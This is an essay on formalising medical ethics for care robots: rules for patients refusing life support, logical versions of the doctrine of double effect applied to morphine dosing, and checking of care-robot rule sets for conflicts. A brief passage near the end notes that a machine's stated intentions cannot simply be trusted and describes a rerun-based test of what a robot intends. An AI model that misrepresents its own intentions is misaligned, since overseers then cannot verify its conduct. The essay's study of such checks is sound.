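Two doctors can give the same drug with the same knowledge and differ only in what they intend. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, use the example of someone who goes to the dentist knowing that the filling will hurt, but not intending the pain. An operator for intention therefore must not behave like Ob in SDL, where whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory, because people would then intend all the consequences of their plans.

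A valid refusal requires capacity for the decision at hand, so "has capacity" has to refer to a patient, a decision and a time. An advance directive states what treatment a patient would refuse if they lost capacity, so it involves both the time it was written and the time it applies. The American Medical Association holds that the present wishes of a patient with capacity always take precedence over a directive. Wessex LMCs, which represents family doctors in southern England, advises that an advance care plan is not legally binding but that doctors must consider it when judging a patient's best interests. The Mental Capacity Act makes a valid and applicable advance refusal binding, so a robot that recorded both documents simply as "patient's wishes" would treat one of them wrongly.

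### Why a flat ban fails

The simplest protection for a patient on a ventilator is Fo(off), where "off" means that the ventilator goes off. Let "refused" mean that the patient has capacity and has refused the ventilator. The SDL theorem that forbids an overdose followed by its antidote also applies here:

1. Fo(off).
2. Fo(off and refused), because Fo(p) implies Fo(p and q).

So the ban covers switching the ventilator off at the patient's own request. Suppose the hospital adds the right to refuse treatment, written as "refused implies Ob(off)". The rules then contradict each other only once a patient refuses, when both Ob(off) and Ob(not off) follow, so the problem can go unnoticed until then, as it did with Chisholm's surgeon. The ban on ending life support in code O* has the same defect.

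Restricting the ban to the robot's own acts is less harmful, because a nurse can still honour the patient's refusal. But the robot then has no obligation to tell the nurse, so the patient could remain overnight on a machine they have refused.

### A rule with conditions

A better rule needs some vocabulary. For one patient and one life-sustaining treatment, let

- *capable* mean that the patient has capacity for this decision now;
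- *refuses* mean that the patient refuses the treatment now;
- *directive* mean that a valid advance directive refuses it in circumstances like these;
- *silent* mean that no directive covers the case;
- *surrogate* mean that the person entitled to decide for the patient refuses it;
- *authorised* mean that the doctor in charge has checked the refusal and authorised the robot to act.

A refusal is valid if one of three things holds:

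valid = (capable and refuses) or (not capable and directive) or (not capable and silent and surrogate).

The rules are then:

1. valid implies Ob(not treated).
2. (valid and authorised) implies Pe(the robot stops the treatment).
3. not (valid and authorised) implies Fo(the robot stops the treatment).
4. (valid and not authorised) implies Ob(the robot reports the refusal to the doctor).
5. (not capable and not valid and urgent) implies Ob(treated).

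Here "urgent" means that the patient urgently needs medically appropriate treatment. Rule 5 follows *AMA Code Says* (2018), which advises doctors to treat in an emergency if no directive is available.

Rule 1 names no agent, which is an advantage here. The General Medical Council's *Treatment and care towards the end of life* allows doctors to withdraw from a patient's care if their beliefs lead them to object to complying with a refusal. Rule 1 is compatible with this because it can place the duty to comply on the ward rather than on every individual doctor. Rule 1 also forbids the robot to start a refused treatment, even with authorisation. The robot may stop a refused treatment only with authorisation, because wrongly switching off a ventilator can kill within minutes.

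| Patient | Valid refusal? | The ward | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, has capacity, refuses the ventilator | Yes | must stop ventilation | may stop it if authorised, otherwise must report |
| Unconscious, with a directive refusing ventilation | Yes | must stop ventilation | may stop it if authorised, otherwise must report |
| Unconscious, no directive and no surrogate | No | must treat if the need is urgent | must not stop it |

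In one variation, the patient with the directive wakes, has capacity and asks to stay on the ventilator. "Valid" then becomes false and the directive no longer applies, which matches the American Medical Association's order of priority.

If a relative of the third patient arrives at dawn with a directive refusing ventilation, the duty to treat lapses and rule 1 applies instead. *AMA Code Says* likewise allows doctors to withdraw treatment once they learn it goes against the patient's preferences, though it states this as a permission. Before then, "no directive" meant only that nobody had found one. Treating in the meantime is the safer mistake, because the ward can still stop later.

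The rules do badly if the third patient is still unconscious after two months. The American Medical Association considers it appropriate to stop an intervention that no longer helps to achieve the patient's goals, but the definition of "valid" does not include this ground. The hospital could add a recorded decision by the clinical team as a ground, but the formula would then represent the hardest judgement in the case with a single symbol. The General Medical Council requires a thorough assessment before such a decision, and asks doctors to allow for a range of possibilities because it can be hard to tell when a patient is approaching death. It also asks for clear arrangements for reviewing decisions, so the "authorised" status ought to expire.

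### The doctrine of double effect in symbols

None of these rules mentions intention, because the ward must respect a valid refusal whatever the doctor intends. Intention matters when the treatment itself may cause death. Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) asks what a robot nurse should do if a cancer patient begs for more morphine and the supervising doctor is unavailable to approve it.

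Many doctors would apply the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who held that killing an attacker can be lawful if the defender intends only to survive. Joseph Mangan's 1949 version has four conditions: the act must be good or neutral in itself, the agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one, the bad effect must not produce the good one, and there must be a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

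Two groups had turned the doctrine into logic programs by 2016, Fiona Berreby and colleagues in one and Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya in the other. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, thought these languages too weak for reasoning about what agents know and intend. They used the *deontic cognitive event calculus* instead. Its core, the event calculus, is a first-order language for events and the changeable facts, or *fluents*, that they start and end, such as "the patient is in pain". The calculus adds operators for attitudes and duties:

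- K(a, t, p): agent a knows at time t that p.
- B(a, t, p): a believes at t that p.
- I(a, t, p): a intends at t that p.
- Ob(a, t, s, p): in situation s, a ought at t to bring it about that p.

A rule of inference derives intentions from duties. From B(a, t, s), B(a, t, Ob(a, t, s, p)) and Ob(a, t, s, p), it derives K(a, t, I(a, t, p)). If an agent believes it is in a situation where it has a duty, and it does have that duty there, then it knows that it intends to fulfil the duty. A robot therefore gets these intentions from the duties its programmers have entered.

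Let G be the agent's background knowledge and m(f, y) the utility of fluent f at time y. A good effect is a fluent of positive utility that the action starts or one of negative utility that it ends, and a bad effect is the reverse. An action x by agent a at time t complies with the doctrine up to a time limit H if it meets these conditions:

- *F1.* G does not prove Ob(a, t, s, not x). The action is not forbidden.
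- *F2.* G proves that the sum, over all times y from t + 1 to H, of m(f, y) for the fluents x starts, minus m(f, y) for those it ends, is greater than c. The good outweighs the bad by more than a chosen positive amount c.
- *F3a.* G proves I(a, t, g) for at least one good effect g. The agent intends something good, and F2 must still hold if we ignore the good effects it does not intend.
- *F3b.* G does not prove I(a, t, b) for any bad effect b. The agent intends nothing bad.
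- *F4.* G proves not (b ▷ g) for every bad effect b and good effect g. No bad effect is a means to a good one.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also describe a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have been in the situation. They left it out of the formal version because it requires difficult reasoning about what would have been true in other circumstances.

Their published formula for F1 has an extra "not" in front of the duty. Read literally, it rejects any action that G proves to be permitted, which is clearly not what they meant. Even the corrected condition is weaker than the standard Bringsjord and colleagues set in 2006, which required a robot to prove that an action was permitted. F3b has a similar weakness, because if nobody records a machine's intentions, nothing bad can be proved about them and the condition holds.

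In the test for means, written ▷, we check whether b is a means to a later effect g by removing from G every formula that mentions an object involved in b. If g no longer follows, b was a means to it. For example, a stone hitting a window is a means to the window breaking, because the break no longer follows once we remove the formulas that mention the stone.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the conditions on two trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill two people. In one, the agent can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill a third person. In the other, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing the third person in front of it, which kills that person. Without the third person, diverting the trolley would still save the two, but pushing would not. The prover confirmed that diverting meets all the formal conditions and that pushing fails only F4.

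The two problems required 39 and 38 formulas. Each simulation run took 0.6 to 1.1 seconds. Checking F1, F3a and F3b took 0.57 seconds for both problems together, and checking F4 took 0.49 seconds for diverting and 0.055 seconds for pushing. These times are short enough for a ward, but like Hyper's, they come from a very small set of formulas.

### Causal models and HERA

In 2016 Martin Mose Bentzen, of the Technical University of Denmark, proposed another way to formalise the doctrine, using a model of actions, causes, intentions and utilities. Whether an act is permitted depends on whether a certain formula is true in the model. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, turned this into a software library called HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"). The library can also apply utilitarian or other principles to the same model. A robot called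 IMMANUEL uses the library and explains its judgements aloud.

A HERA model consists of true-or-false variables for actions and consequences, with an equation for each consequence that specifies what makes it true. In one of the team's examples, a care robot tells the elderly Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises:

- false belief := lie
- motivated := false belief
- exercises := motivated
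- healthy := exercises

A false belief has utility −1, good health +5, and health is the intended consequence.

HERA tests for causes by switching a variable. One event is a *but-for cause* of another if both happen and, when we set the first to false and recalculate, the second becomes false too. An action's direct consequences are those of which it is a but-for cause. Write u for utility and c ⇝ d for "c is a but-for cause of d". An action a is permitted under double effect if:

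1. u(a) ≥ 0. The act itself is good or indifferent.
2. u(c) ≥ 0 for every intended consequence c. The agent intends nothing bad.
3. u(c) > 0 for some intended consequence c. The agent intends something good.
4. There are no direct consequences c and d with c ⇝ d, u(c) < 0 and u(d) > 0. Nothing bad is a means to something good.
5. The utilities of the direct consequences add up to more than 0.

The lie has a total of +4 and fails only the fourth condition. If we set "false belief" to false, "healthy" also becomes false, so the false belief is a means to health. Double effect therefore forbids the lie, although HERA's utilitarian principle permits it.

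### A dose of morphine

Suppose a dying patient is in severe pain, and a dose of morphine will relieve it but may also slow the patient's breathing and bring death forward to tonight. In HERA's notation:

- relief := dose
- slow breathing := dose
- death tonight := slow breathing

Suppose relief has utility +5, slow breathing −1 and death tonight −3, and relief is the only intended consequence. HERA permits the dose because the dose itself is morally indifferent, the intended effect is good, neither harm is a means to relief, and the total utility is +1. The harms are not means because relief would remain if either "slow breathing" or "death tonight" were set to false.

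If the doctor instead gives an injection that stops the heart, the pain ends only because the patient dies, so relief := death tonight. Setting the death to false makes the relief false, so condition 4 forbids the injection even if the doctor wants only the relief. The verdicts on both drugs match those from Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's informal conditions.

Under the formal test for means, F4 forbids the morphine along with the lethal injection. Suppose a patient given morphine breathes more slowly at ten o'clock and is free of pain at half past. To test whether the slow breathing is a means to the relief, we delete every formula that mentions an object involved in the slow breathing. The patient is one of those objects, so we delete the formula connecting morphine with this patient's relief. The relief then no longer follows, and the slow breathing counts as a means.

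Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that their definition becomes counterintuitive when the good and bad effects share an object, and call it a first attempt. In medicine, unlike in trolley problems, the harm and the benefit usually fall on the same person. They also sketch a test for planning programs, in which an effect is a means only if some action in the plan has it as a precondition and a later action produces the good effect. No step in the plan "give morphine" requires the patient's breathing to slow, so this version would permit the dose.

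HERA has trouble with how the modeller describes the death. Suppose the variable is "dies" instead of "death tonight", with the equation

dies := disease or slow breathing.

The disease would kill the patient even without the dose, so the dose is not a but-for cause of "dies", and HERA excludes the death from its evaluation. The same would be true of ten times the dose, as long as relief remained the only intended consequence.

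Lindner and colleagues' own article includes an example of this, in which a boat will sink unless the crew throws the heaviest passenger overboard. HERA's double-effect principle permits throwing the passenger overboard, because that passenger would drown with everyone else anyway. In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge the general problem that shooting someone who is about to die of poison is not a but-for cause of the death. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses a broader definition of cause, under which a poisoner counts as a cause of a death that would have happened some other way. For dying patients, a hospital needs either such a definition or variables that include the time of death.

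F2 has the opposite problem. It adds up what an action starts and ends without comparing the result with what would have happened otherwise. Unless the utilities account for timing, a death a day early counts the same as one thirty years early.

The way a case is modelled can also determine whether a harm counts as a means or a side effect. Some patients whose distress no painkiller relieves receive sedatives that keep them unconscious. If unconsciousness has utility −1 and the end of the distress depends on it, HERA forbids the sedation. If unconsciousness has utility 0 and a further consequence, "can no longer talk to family", has utility −1, HERA permits giving the same drug to the same patient.

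Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe meeting this problem in Juno, their group's reimplementation of HERA. A smart home would not evacuate people from a fire at night. People needed the lights to get out, but "lights on" had utility −1 because it used electricity, and this ruled out a rescue with utility 10. The group could not at first agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards modelling the electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on.

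A formula that never allows a harm as a means, however small, is stricter than the doctrine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a surgeon may amputate a limb to save a life. HERA's double-effect formula forbids amputation if losing the leg has negative utility and the patient's survival depends on losing it. Lindner and Bentzen's Kantian principle permits it, because the patient harmed by the surgery also benefits from it. The principle forbids suicide to escape pain, on the ground that a dead person cannot benefit from anything. That conclusion also depends on the modeller's choices, since marking death as good for the patient would reverse it.

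The same holds for HERA's double-effect principle. If a patient welcomes death and the modeller assigns death a utility of +1, the lethal injection passes all five conditions. Strictly speaking, the doctrine no longer applies, because it concerns harms. A hospital that still wanted to forbid such injections could give the act itself a negative utility, or prohibit it outright in the deontic calculus so that it fails F1.

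### What the evidence and the patient add

The case involves an effect that "may" happen, and neither system can represent that uncertainty. In HERA's equations, an effect either happens or does not. Lindner and colleagues allow for uncertainty about values but leave uncertainty about causes to future work. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had no way to handle any uncertainty.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, specialists in palliative care regard it as a myth that opioids such as morphine hasten death when doctors adjust the dose carefully. *End-of-Life and Palliative Care in a Critical Care Setting* reports that most studies in intensive care found no link between the dose of painkillers or sedatives and the time of death. One study linked higher doses to earlier death, and another linked higher opioid doses to later death. *Effect of Opioids on Survival in Patients with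 Cancer* describes 13 studies of patients in their last days or weeks, with mixed results and generally weak methods.

The equation linking an ordinary, careful dose of morphine to death the same night is probably wrong, and the dose needs no special justification. A robot using that equation would weigh a harm that rarely occurs. If it gave the death slightly more weight, it would leave patients in pain, as doctors do when they mistakenly believe that such a dose hastens death.

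The conditions of double effect also leave out consent. A patient may prefer to bear some pain in order to stay lucid with their family, but that preference would not change the verdict. In its *AMA Code of Medical Ethics' Opinions on Care* (2013), the American Medical Association held that the patient's preferences should prevail when sustaining life conflicts with relieving suffering. A robot would therefore have to check for consent or refusal separately, before applying the double-effect conditions.

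Neither system produces a duty to relieve the pain. HERA's double-effect principle does not apply to doing nothing, because in its models refraining from an act never directly causes harm. Robohub's robot could determine that the extra morphine is permitted, but not that leaving the patient in agony is wrong. For the same reason, HERA distinguishes withholding treatment from withdrawing it, although professional guidance treats the two alike. In HERA, never starting a ventilator counts as refraining, so the principle does not apply, but switching one off counts as an act that causes death.

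Deep sedation until death is a difficult case for the doctrine. US Chief Justice William Rehnquist cited double effect to defend the practice in a 1997 Supreme Court decision. The doctor Timothy Quill and two colleagues replied that doctors who also withdraw food and fluids intend to hasten death, which the doctrine forbids. They did not conclude that the practice was wrong, because patients may refuse food and fluids. The refusal rule above gives the same result regardless of the doctor's intention.

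### Whether intention should matter

Critics of the doctrine, such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that a bad intention shows what is wrong with a person's reasoning but does not make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. For example, two nurses might give the same dose for the same pain, one of them hoping the patient will die and leave her an inheritance. If a colleague stopped that nurse, the patient would stay in pain because of the nurse's motive, which has no bearing on the patient's need for the dose.

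An example meant to support the doctrine shows the same difficulty. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog, one of which has learned to like killing dogs. Hitting the dog complies with the doctrine for the ordinary car but not for the car that likes killing dogs, even though nobody would want that car to hit the person instead.

The case for considering intention is stronger when we look beyond a single act. A doctor who aims to relieve pain stops raising the dose when the pain goes, while one who aims at death keeps raising it. For a machine that will treat hundreds of patients, this is a good reason to check its goals before installing it, even if the critics are right that intention doesn't matter when judging each injection.

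Someone still has to identify the intentions, and people do this badly. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call an effect intentional when they disapprove of it. A modeller who thinks a dose was wrong may therefore list the death as intended, and the program's verdict will then reflect the modeller's opinion. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think it is impossible to verify that a machine follows the doctrine if only its inputs and outputs can be observed, since asking it about its intentions would mean trusting its answer.

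A behavioural test can partly establish what a robot intends without reading its internal states, provided engineers can rerun its decisions. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) sets out a definition by Ward and colleagues, under which an agent intends an outcome if it would have chosen differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Suppose a robot gives a patient morphine. If it withholds the dose when engineers rerun the decision with the patient's relief guaranteed, then relief was its reason for giving the dose. If it still gives the dose when the patient is certain to die that night anyway, it was not giving the dose to cause the death.

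Researchers still disagree about what an intention is in a machine. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) finds no consensus on a formal definition. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) describes accounts in which a system can act for reasons without having mental states.

Khaitovich and Özgün argue that an agent can intend one outcome and not another, even when it knows the two are equivalent. In their example, a patient will certainly lose his teeth without a treatment that halves the risk. He intends to save them with a 50% chance, but does not intend to lose them with a 50% chance. Their logic allows this by restricting intentions to what bears on the agent's decision and lies within its control. This works for the patient, but it makes an old objection to double effect harder to answer. If intentions can be this fine-grained, a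 doctor who stops a patient's heart might claim to have intended only to end the pain. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness and have not agreed on a solution. A test for means, such as HERA's fourth condition, rules out the doctor's act whatever the doctor claims to intend.

### Later versions and how to check them

Since 2017 researchers have mostly extended the causal approach. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) applies it to whole plans and identifies the feature that makes a plan impermissible, such as a lie. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) presents a logic program that implements a definition of causation for sequences of actions. Sequences matter in palliative care, where a nurse gives many doses and each one may not be decisive on its own.

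Dennis and Fisher recommend choosing scenarios with a clear right answer and checking that the system always gives it. Their smart home, for example, should evacuate people in every fire, by day or night. They consider these checks necessary even if the people affected have approved the values in the model, because few of them would notice what the rules imply. A hospital could run the same checks on the cases of the three patients and the morphine dose, using a model checker to vary everything else.

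Some newer systems state the doctrine in plain English. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a "deontological" AI agent. One article of the constitution forbids harm intended as a means or an end, but potentially permits harm foreseen as a side effect. This wording avoids the risk of errors in equations, but the article gives no test for deciding whether a sedated patient's unconsciousness is a means or a side effect.

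## Checking care-robot rules written by clinicians, lawyers and ethicists, 2022 to 2026

Until about 2020, the people who built provers for machine ethics usually invented the ethical codes too, as Bringsjord's group did with O*. Since 2022, researchers, many of them at the universities of York and Toronto, have asked lawyers, ethicists, psychologists and occasionally doctors to write rules for robots that engineers are building or already running. The researchers call these SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. Rules from several professions clash, overlap and leave gaps, so the researchers use their programs mainly to debug the rules.

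In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) divide the whole process into five stages: listing what the robot can do, writing the rules, checking them, building them into the robot and verifying its design. A project that cannot complete a stage should stop there. They consider this a good outcome because it keeps a robot that might violate people's norms out of their homes.

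### From a principle to a rule about curtains

Beverley Townsend of York Law School and colleagues published a method for writing such rules in 2022. The participants first choose the principles that matter for a particular robot. For each principle, they look for a *proxy*, something concrete that can stand in for it, and match the proxy to one of the robot's capabilities. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, the user's assent is a proxy for autonomy, and the robot checks for it using voice recognition. The participants then write a first rule. If it clashes with another principle or relies on something the robot cannot do, they add a defeater or revise the rule, and check it again.

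Townsend and colleagues worked through the case of a nursing-home robot whose user asks it to open the curtains. We can reconstruct the steps roughly like this:

| Principle | Proxy | Capability | What it adds to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | the robot does what the user asks | understanding speech, moving curtains | open the curtains on request |
| Privacy | nobody outside sees the user undressed | telling whether the user is dressed | unless the user is undressed |
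| Well-being | the user's distress ends quickly | recognising distress | unless the user is highly distressed |

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, reproduce the finished rule. In slightly different words, it is:

> When the user asks for the curtains to be opened, the robot opens them. If the user is undressed, the robot leaves them closed and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

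The last clause lets distress override privacy. Some relatives would object, since a resident with dementia may be distressed, undressed and unaware of the people outside. The method puts the decision in a sentence that the relatives can read, though it does not settle the disagreement. A good carer would probably fetch a dressing gown, but the rule can require that only if the robot is able to do it. This is one reason to list the robot's capabilities before writing the rules.

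### A language for the rules

The SLEEC language has two kinds of term. *Events*, such as OpenCurtainRequest, happen at a particular moment. *Measures*, such as underDressed, are facts that the robot can look up. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, use this simpler version of the curtain rule:

> when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed

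The language covers all four things that the night-ward rule had to settle. The robot is always the one who acts, and a rule can state conditions, a deadline and exceptions. The language has no operator for "obligatory", because every response is a duty. It has no operator for "permitted" either, so the robot may do whatever the rules do not forbid. Bringsjord and colleagues instead wanted a robot that acts only when it can prove that the action is permitted.

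In this version of the curtain rule, the defeater has no response of its own, so it only cancels the robot's duty to open the curtains. The robot could still open them and expose an undressed user to the street without breaking any rule. To protect the user's privacy, the writers would have to add "then not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes" to the defeater.

A rule can also include a fallback. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, give the example of a robot that must examine a patient within 30 minutes of meeting them, "otherwise" visit the patient within another 5 minutes. The second duty is a contrary-to-duty obligation, but it avoids the problem in Chisholm's surgeon example because it starts only after the first deadline has passed. If the robot meets the second deadline, the whole rule counts as obeyed, so a hospital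 that wants to know about late examinations has to log them separately.

### Pairs of rules and whole sets

One of the two main ways to check the rules is to compare them in pairs. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt (2024), in *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Requirements*, present SLEEC-TK, a toolkit that does this using a timed process algebra, a mathematical language for describing which sequences of events a system can go through. An event called *tock* marks the passing of one unit of time. The toolkit turns each rule into a process, and a model checker explores how two processes behave when run side by side. If one process blocks the next *tock* until the robot calls for help, while the other blocks the call, neither can continue, so the two rules conflict. The checker also finds redundant pairs, in which a robot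 that obeys one rule always obeys the other.

Some conflicts need three rules. Consider these, for the robot on the night ward:

1. When a patient refuses a dose, notify the nurse within 5 minutes.
2. After notifying the nurse, leave the room within 5 minutes.
3. When a patient refuses a dose, do not leave the room for 15 minutes.

The robot can obey any two of the three rules, but under all three, a single refusal requires it both to leave by minute 10 and to stay until minute 15.

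Feng and colleagues built a program called LEGOS-SLEEC to check whole sets. It translates every rule into first-order logic, with objects for events and a time for each object. The simple curtain rule becomes:

For every OpenCurtainRequest c, if the user is not underdressed at time(c), then there is an OpenCurtain event o with time(c) ≤ time(o) ≤ time(c) + 30.

The program then adds a further claim to the rules and looks for a sequence of events that satisfies everything. It can test for these problems:

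- *Conflict in every case.* The added claim is that a rule's trigger occurs. If no sequence fits, nobody can trigger the rule without causing a breach. This would happen if another rule forbade opening the curtains for 40 minutes after any request.
- *Redundancy.* The added claim is that the robot breaks one particular rule while obeying the others. If no sequence fits, the others already imply it. Furbach and colleagues used the same idea to test whether a norm was new.
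- *Over-restrictiveness.* The added claim is something the robot must be able to do, such as staying with a user for 30 minutes after a fall. If the rules require it to call support within 10 minutes of the fall and to leave within 15 minutes of calling, it has to go by minute 25 at the latest.
- *Insufficiency.* The added claim is something that should never happen, such as open curtains while the user is undressed. Here a sequence that fits is bad news, because it shows how the robot could do this and still obey every rule.
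- *Situational conflict.* The program looks for a history in which the robot has broken no rule so far but can no longer avoid breaking one.

The test for insufficiency can find only the dangers that somebody has listed. The search for situational conflicts finds cases in which the rules forbid an event throughout the period when another rule requires it, but it misses conflicts that arise only through further steps.

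### What the checks found

Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS-SLEEC on nine rule sets with 233 rules in all. The other five concerned drones, cars, factories and data protection, but four were for health and care:

| System | Rules | Situational conflicts | Redundant rules | Insufficiencies | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI, a home-care robot | 39 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Body sensors that detect emergencies | 29 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
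| Robot that helps people dress | 31 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| DAISY, triage in an emergency department | 26 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Across all nine sets, the program found 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 insufficiencies, and raised 6 false alarms. It took less than a minute per set. The four counts add up to 68, but the abstract gives a total of 62 problems. The difference equals the number of false alarms, so only one of the totals may include them.

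The people who wrote the rules also decided which problems were real. They were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. All were co-authors of the article, though Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the team that built the program. They are well placed to judge whether a conflict matters to them, but their judgement is not an independent test of the tool. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) describe a study with the same number of rules but with a doctor in place of one of the engineers, and report 40 problems. In both accounts, clinicians had little part in writing the rules.

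The writers had already met to read and discuss the rules, which probably explains why the program found no rules that conflict in every case. The remaining conflicts arose only in certain situations. Each involved two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 measures in the set, so a committee could easily have overlooked it. The writers said that running the program first would have saved them at least ten hours. They resolved most problems by adding a rule, which suggests that they had more often forgotten something than contradicted themselves. Nobody planted errors in the rules to see how many the program would miss.

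Some problems led the rule writers to discuss ethical questions, such as whether it is bad for patients to be able to disconnect the sensors that track their health. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, found a related conflict in a later version of the body-sensor rules. If a patient switches from full to partial monitoring while the system is tracking them outdoors, the new consent requires the tracking to stop, but another rule requires it to continue. They propose that people negotiate such conflicts, and they class autonomy and privacy, unlike safety, among the values that allow trade-offs. Treating autonomy as negotiable fits poorly with the American Medical Association's position on stopping treatment, which puts the patient's refusal first.

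A conflict is hard to fix if you cannot read the checker's output. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) had a language model explain the conflicts in ordinary English and suggest repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each got 25 minutes per task. They fixed all four faults in a rule set with the explanations, but only two without them.

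The checkers also don't interpret the words in the rules. Feng and colleagues give the example of a robot that must mute its notifications when its battery is low and must also send the user a warning. A person would see the conflict, but the checker treats "MuteNotifications" and "SendUserWarning" as unrelated symbols. The team's program uses a language model to suggest which terms exclude or imply one another, removes suggestions that contradict each other, and leaves the final choice to the people who wrote the rules.

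### A fall and a smoke alarm

ALMI, the home-care robot in the table, is a mobile robot with an arm. It helps a user with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and it calls for help if the user falls or there is a fire. Calinescu and colleagues use two of its rules to show how a conflict arises. In plain English, they are:

> R2: After a smoke alarm, the robot must call emergency support within 2 minutes.

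> R3: If the robot detects the user on the floor, it must call within 4 minutes, unless the user does not assent, in which case it must not call for 4 minutes.

Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and does not assent to a call. R3 forbids the robot to call until minute 4. If the smoke alarm goes off at minute t, R2 requires a call by minute t + 2.

| Alarm at minute | R2 requires a call by minute | R3 forbids a call until minute | Can the robot obey both? |
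|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | No |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | No |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | Yes, by calling between minutes 4 and 5 |

The rules therefore conflict when t is under 2. They also conflict at exactly 2 if the ban includes its last instant, as it does in the semantics of Feng and colleagues. These figures come from the rules in the paper's table, but its text describes a three-minute ban and a conflict whenever the alarm follows within three minutes of the fall. With that ban and a two-minute deadline, only an alarm in the first minute would cause a conflict.

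Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. If the alarm follows the fall, the robot always has time to call, because R2 never sets a deadline before minute 2. But a conflict remains if the alarm comes first. If it goes off 90 seconds before the fall and the robot has not called yet, the two-minute deadline comes 30 seconds into the ban.

A robot that calls as soon as it hears the alarm never gets into this position, but R2 does not require it to call immediately. A better repair would be to make the smoke alarm an exception to the ban. Calinescu and colleagues describe a safeguard in the running robot that gives the alarm priority over the user's lack of assent. Their revised rules do not contain this priority, so the rules being checked differ slightly from what the robot would do.

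The shorter ban also has a weakness, because after one minute nothing stops the robot from calling an ambulance for someone who has clearly refused one. The original rule had the same weakness after four minutes.

### A patient who cannot answer

R3 has a worse fault. It relies on a measure called humanAssents, which is true if the user agrees to the call. The defeater "not humanAssents" was meant to respect a refusal, but it also applies when the user is unconscious and cannot agree. The rule then forbids the robot to call an ambulance for four minutes. After that the robot may call, but no rule requires it to.

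The mistake is to treat the absence of assent as a refusal. Calinescu and colleagues repair it with a new measure, userResponsive, and combine this with the shorter ban:

> R3′: If the robot detects the user on the floor, it must call within 4 minutes, unless the user is responsive and does not assent, in which case it must not call for 1 minute.

| User on the floor | R3 | R3′ |
|---|---|---|
| Assents | call within 4 minutes | call within 4 minutes |
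| Awake and refuses | no call for 4 minutes | no call for 1 minute |
| Unconscious | no call for 4 minutes | call within 4 minutes |

They classify the fault as over-restrictiveness, since R3 prevents the robot from doing something that its purpose requires. LEGOS-SLEEC can confirm this only if someone states the purpose and adds that an unresponsive person cannot assent, because the program treats "responsive" and "assents" as unrelated. A person who can describe the problem that clearly has more or less found it already. The program is more useful afterwards, for checking that the repair has not caused problems with any of the other 38 rules.

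R3′ still does not address the user's capacity to refuse help. ALMI is for people with cognitive impairments, and a user who has hit their head may refuse help without understanding what has happened. The legal presumption of capacity would apply, and a robot is not equipped to rebut it. The rule could require the robot to contact a relative or a nurse after any refusal, so that a person would judge the user's capacity.

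### Checking the robot's design

*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) extends the process-algebra method from checking the rules themselves to checking whether a robot's design follows them. Engineers draw the robot's behaviour as a diagram in a language called RoboChart, and a program translates the diagram into the same algebra as the rules. A model checker then searches for a sequence of events that the design allows but a rule forbids.

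A rule may depend on the temperature of the room, but it should not matter whether the robot has its own thermometer or gets the reading from the heating system. The ordinary way to compare a design with a specification does not quite allow for this, so the method treats measures, such as temperature, differently from the events that the robot has to carry out.

Calinescu and colleagues describe a design for ALMI in which the engineers have made the robot finish its current task before it deals with an emergency. Checking this against R3 produces a counterexample, which in plain words runs as follows:

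1. It is mealtime. The user is not busy, so the robot tells them.
2. One minute passes, and the robot starts to fetch the ingredients.
3. The user falls.
4. Three minutes pass before the robot abandons the ingredients.
5. Two more minutes pass. The user assents, and the robot calls for help.

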